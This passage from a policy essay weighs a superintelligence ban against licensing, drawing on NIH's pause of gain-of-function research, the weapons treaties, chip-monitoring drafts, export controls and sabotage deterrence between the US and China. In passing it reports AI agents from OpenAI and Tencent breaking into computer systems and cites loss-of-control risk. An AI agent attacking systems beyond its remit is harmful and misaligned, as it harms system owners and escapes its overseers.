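Many of them concerned tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 such awards. NIH had flagged 12 of them because they might make the bacterium resist treatment or evade detection. According to the group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find out how tuberculosis already resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat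 it, so experts don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic.

NIH staff had tried to leave some projects off the list. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency says staff were supposed to identify every project that could fit the definition, but had "inappropriately" judged which ones did. The deputy director, Matthew Memoli, therefore ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing *The Washington Post*, says he overrode experts who considered nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe. Memoli also named 172 more awards that the government might suspend.

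Treatment Action Group has an obvious interest in tuberculosis funding, but NIH's account confirms that officials chose to stop projects before examining them. The phrase "could lead to" in the Sanders–Casar bill encourages the same approach to AI.

We can't tell from the suspensions how many people will suffer, because some of the studies might have led to a treatment and others to nothing. The suspensions also came from a temporary measure, and a permanent system with a proper review might have cleared most of the projects within weeks. But *Science* reported, in an article that Huxiu republished in Chinese in September 2026, that the 40 projects would stay suspended under the new policy and that NIH had since paused at least several more. Some of the suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

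In a letter about the 2025 suspensions, the American Society for Microbiology argued that the research was already under close scrutiny and that stopping it left the country more vulnerable to disease. Critics of risky virology were divided over the May order. Reason (2025) reports that Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called it a "major step". Others were disappointed that it did not immediately ban federal funding for all research that met the White House's definition.

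### How scientists judge the July 2026 policy

Wain-Hobson calls the policy that followed excellent, and challenges its opponents to name one case in which dangerous, rather than ordinary, gain-of-function research helped anyone develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has also long wanted stricter controls but is much less sure about the policy. He says the ways officials might apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious disease.

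They disagree largely because the text leaves so much to the people who apply it. ASM (2026) objects that the line between dangerous gain-of-function research and research that might become dangerous is ambiguous. Only the second kind can still get federal money. A cautious scientist may avoid both by studying something else, and nobody would have a record of the research they decided not to do.

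W. Ian Lipkin, a virus researcher at Columbia University, and the risk scholar Baruch Fischhoff warned in *The Baltimore Sun* that when laboratories close, their staff scatter and the country loses their expertise. Wain-Hobson dismisses this as irrelevant because the policy covers only the dangerous kind of research. His answer is less convincing because NIH suspended the tuberculosis studies under a very similar definition.

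Some critics would rather make the work safer than stop it. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in facilities and training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what gap the new review board fills and who will choose its members. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gives a reasonable answer to the first question when he says that agencies that fund research should no longer review it themselves. AI companies still mostly review their own work, so this part of the policy would be worth copying even for a legislature that didn't want a ban.

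These are predictions, because the policy is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. But it does show that scientists find it harder to know in advance whether they are breaking a rule when legislators replace a list with a description of bad outcomes. A biologist who guesses wrong may lose federal grants, but an AI executive who recklessly does so might go to prison under the Sanders–Casar bill.

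## Whether a ban or a licence could be enforced

A ban backed by the threat of prison deters AI executives only if somebody can find out what their companies have built. Developers can likewise ignore a licensing requirement if nobody notices the training run. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has given governments half a century's experience of a ban that has no system for verifying compliance.

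### What happened to a ban without inspectors

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto. The Soviet Union, which had a veto, joined the treaty in 1975 and then expanded a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and no outsider had the right to inspect the site. Other countries learned how large the programme was only after its scientists began to defect in 1989.

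In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries would have declared their main biological sites and accepted visits. American officials objected that visitors might learn companies' trade secrets and details of the country's biological defences, and would still miss a hidden laboratory. The last objection is hard to dismiss, because a weapons laboratory can be small and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker. The convention still had no independent inspection body in November 2026 (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

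*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared the BWC with four other security arrangements and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the nuclear and chemical ones. Inspections can fail. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and Russia stopped American inspections of its nuclear forces during the war in Ukraine. But once Iran's programme was public, inspectors had powers that nobody had at Sverdlovsk. They could go in, find that Iran had broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

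Even without inspectors, a ban on superintelligence would stop many developers, because a company that needs investors, staff and customers can't easily break a well-known criminal law. It would do little to stop a government that wanted to cheat. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme made the world more dangerous without destroying it, but if Scher and colleagues are right about loss of control, a single secret superintelligence would be enough to destroy the world.

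### Why chips are easier to find than germs

A biologist can grow more of a pathogen from a single vial, but AI chips come from a supply chain that a few companies dominate. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think governments could monitor production.

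The largest training runs need many chips working together, usually in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Scher and colleagues measure capacity in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. If larger groups of chips worked together equally well, the times would shrink in proportion:

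| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ | Could a government find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | With great difficulty |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |

The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement. A developer training a model with about 10²⁶ operations within a few months would need a site that intelligence agencies could probably find. The second row is more worrying for their treaty, which would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations. A developer secretly using 1,000 chips could reach that limit in under two weeks, and nobody knows whether inspectors would find the site in time.

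### From chip records to inspectors on site

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which have inspectors. The draft that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 is much more detailed. The United States and China would lead an international body that monitors AI in roughly this way:

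1. Within 120 days, each country finds every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, moves it to a declared site and enters it in a register. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction.
2. Monitors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
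3. At each site, inspectors use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic to tell whether the chips are training a model or only running an old one. They can repeat a job to check that the owner described it honestly. If they still can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.
4. Developers can train models freely below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must show officials their code and data, use only approved methods and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Above 10²⁴, they need a special exemption.
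5. If a country suspects that another has a hidden site, it can seek a challenge inspection. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers supply the leads.

Most of these steps have precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of each other's missile factories and, in some cases, x-ray vehicles as they left. But a missile is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run. Chips that could report their own use would help, but Scher and colleagues expect good versions to take two to five years to develop, and until then people would have to be at the sites.

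Challenge inspections look like the weakest part of the draft. A council that initially consists of the United States and China would have to approve them by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep using their own spies and satellites as well.

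A licensing regulator could use the same kind of register within one country. Its job would be easier, because a company that applies for a licence has to say where it trains its models and can lose the licence if it lies. But a count of chips shows how much computing a company does, not what its models are doing. A power meter would not have shown that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, for example. The regulator would therefore also need people inside the company to read the logs, as Amodei proposes.

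### How well American chip controls have worked

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. This is the nearest thing to a trial of chip monitoring, and the results are discouraging. Chinese companies have rented computing power in South-East Asia that they could not buy at home. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China.

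On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any country will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. If the data centre's operator refuses to answer questions about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew.

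The American rule's limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed in the table, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days. A rule meant to enforce the draft treaty would have to apply at 16 chips, a limit about 47 times lower. The American rule is meant instead to slow down a competitor.

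Export controls are in one respect harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because the Chinese government never agreed to them and has no reason to help. Under a treaty, it would have promised to register its own chips, but it could also hide some of them far more easily than any smuggler could.

### Cheaper training, copied abilities and military secrets

Chip monitoring would become less useful as training became more efficient, because developers could train the same models with fewer chips, eventually too few for governments to find. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that would take 16 chips two years to train today would take the same chips about nine days four years from now.

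Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well. They think inspectors could enforce this mainly through interviews, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a government could hire a few hundred of them for a secret project.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer copy an ability for much less than it cost to create. In 2025 DeepSeek improved several smaller models with about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its larger R1 model. Suppose that each example is 5,000 tokens long, which makes 4 billion tokens in all, and that the smaller model has 32 billion parameters. The usual formula for training compute gives:

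6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰

This is less than a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could do it in about 13 hours.

A developer who only uses distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is unlikely to get far beyond the stronger model. Under a worldwide ban, distillation would therefore spread existing abilities without producing a superintelligence. It is a bigger problem for licensing, because an unlicensed developer could distil any licensed model on the market. Companies could watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, but those customers can divide their questions among many accounts.

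Open-weight models also limit what licensing can achieve. The best of them trail the best closed models by some months, so a regulator that keeps a dangerous ability off the market may delay it by only those months unless its rules cover open-weight models too. Even then, it could not enforce those rules on developers in other countries or recall copies that people had already downloaded. The draft treaty allows for this by letting people keep using older models, but not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

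An American rule on open-weight models would also affect the competition for customers. Singh reports that developers at a leading Chinese laboratory worry that Washington will restrict their open-weight models. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. If American companies had to keep their models closed, some foreign customers might switch to Chinese models.

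Armed forces would probably be the most reluctant to let inspectors in. The Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its adversaries, according to an Atlantic Council researcher in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The American objection of 2001 would apply more strongly here, because an inspector who reviews training code and data may learn how a weapon works. The draft treaty allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. That might make the treaty acceptable to generals, but it would reduce scrutiny where a government would be most likely to cheat.

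### Threatening to sabotage a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

A country that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else threatens its rivals, because it could lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, and could do so with a cyberattack that spoils the training run or, at the extreme, a missile strike on the data centre. A country that expects this response has little to gain from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what goes on inside and explain in advance how they would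 escalate.

Deterring a rival's superintelligence project by threatening to attack it requires no trust and no legal definition of superintelligence. The main criticism is that a state would not know when to attack. A nuclear power can see missiles coming and retaliate, but a training run for superintelligence might look like work on an ordinary product, and the decisive advance might be an algorithm that outsiders cannot detect. If a state waits for certainty, it may act too late, but if it attacks on suspicion, it could start a war between nuclear powers over a harmless model.

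Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that it would help if countries could see inside each other's data centres, but a country that allows this has already accepted much of what an inspection treaty would require. Sabotage makes more sense as a way of enforcing a treaty than as a substitute for one, though it would still risk starting a war. Scher and colleagues keep it as a last resort and note that chips are easier to disable once countries have gathered them at known sites.

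### Whether a ban would only move the work abroad

Opponents of a national ban fear that companies would leave the country or that foreign competitors would carry on. American companies would find it hard to leave, because they would need advanced chips wherever they went, and Washington already decides where many of those chips may go. The November rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts American companies, but Congress could remove that exemption. In June, officials also used export controls to force Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw two models. In November, Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad at all, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

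Foreign competitors are a more serious problem. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up within about six months. Scher and colleagues expect that even if China stopped too, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the ban worldwide. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the United States gave up its own, which gives some support to this worry.

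The American and Chinese governments' actions in 2026 suggest that neither would stop development alone. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence".

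The United States issued its new chip rule three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two leaders agreed at the meeting that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

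The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. A Chinese economist quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026) concluded that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead.

If Congress banned superintelligence now, Chinese companies would probably continue developing it. China might still accept a limit that bound both countries, but the United States has not offered one. China also has its own reasons to worry. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December that the Chinese company Tencent is among the developers whose AI agents have broken into computer systems.

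Licensing would put less of a country's lead at risk than a ban would, because licensed companies keep working. If a review takes two months and the nearest rival is six months behind, the country keeps most of its lead, though repeated reviews could use it up. A legislature that prefers a ban could pass one that takes effect only when other countries have adopted the same ban and accepted inspections. Such a ban would not give up the lead, but it would offer no protection until then.

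Trager sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes an international body to set standards for AI, modelled on those that govern global finance. In banking, such bodies usually agree on rules that each country's regulators enforce. The same arrangement for AI would need national regulators with the power to refuse a licence, and no American law has yet created such a regulator.
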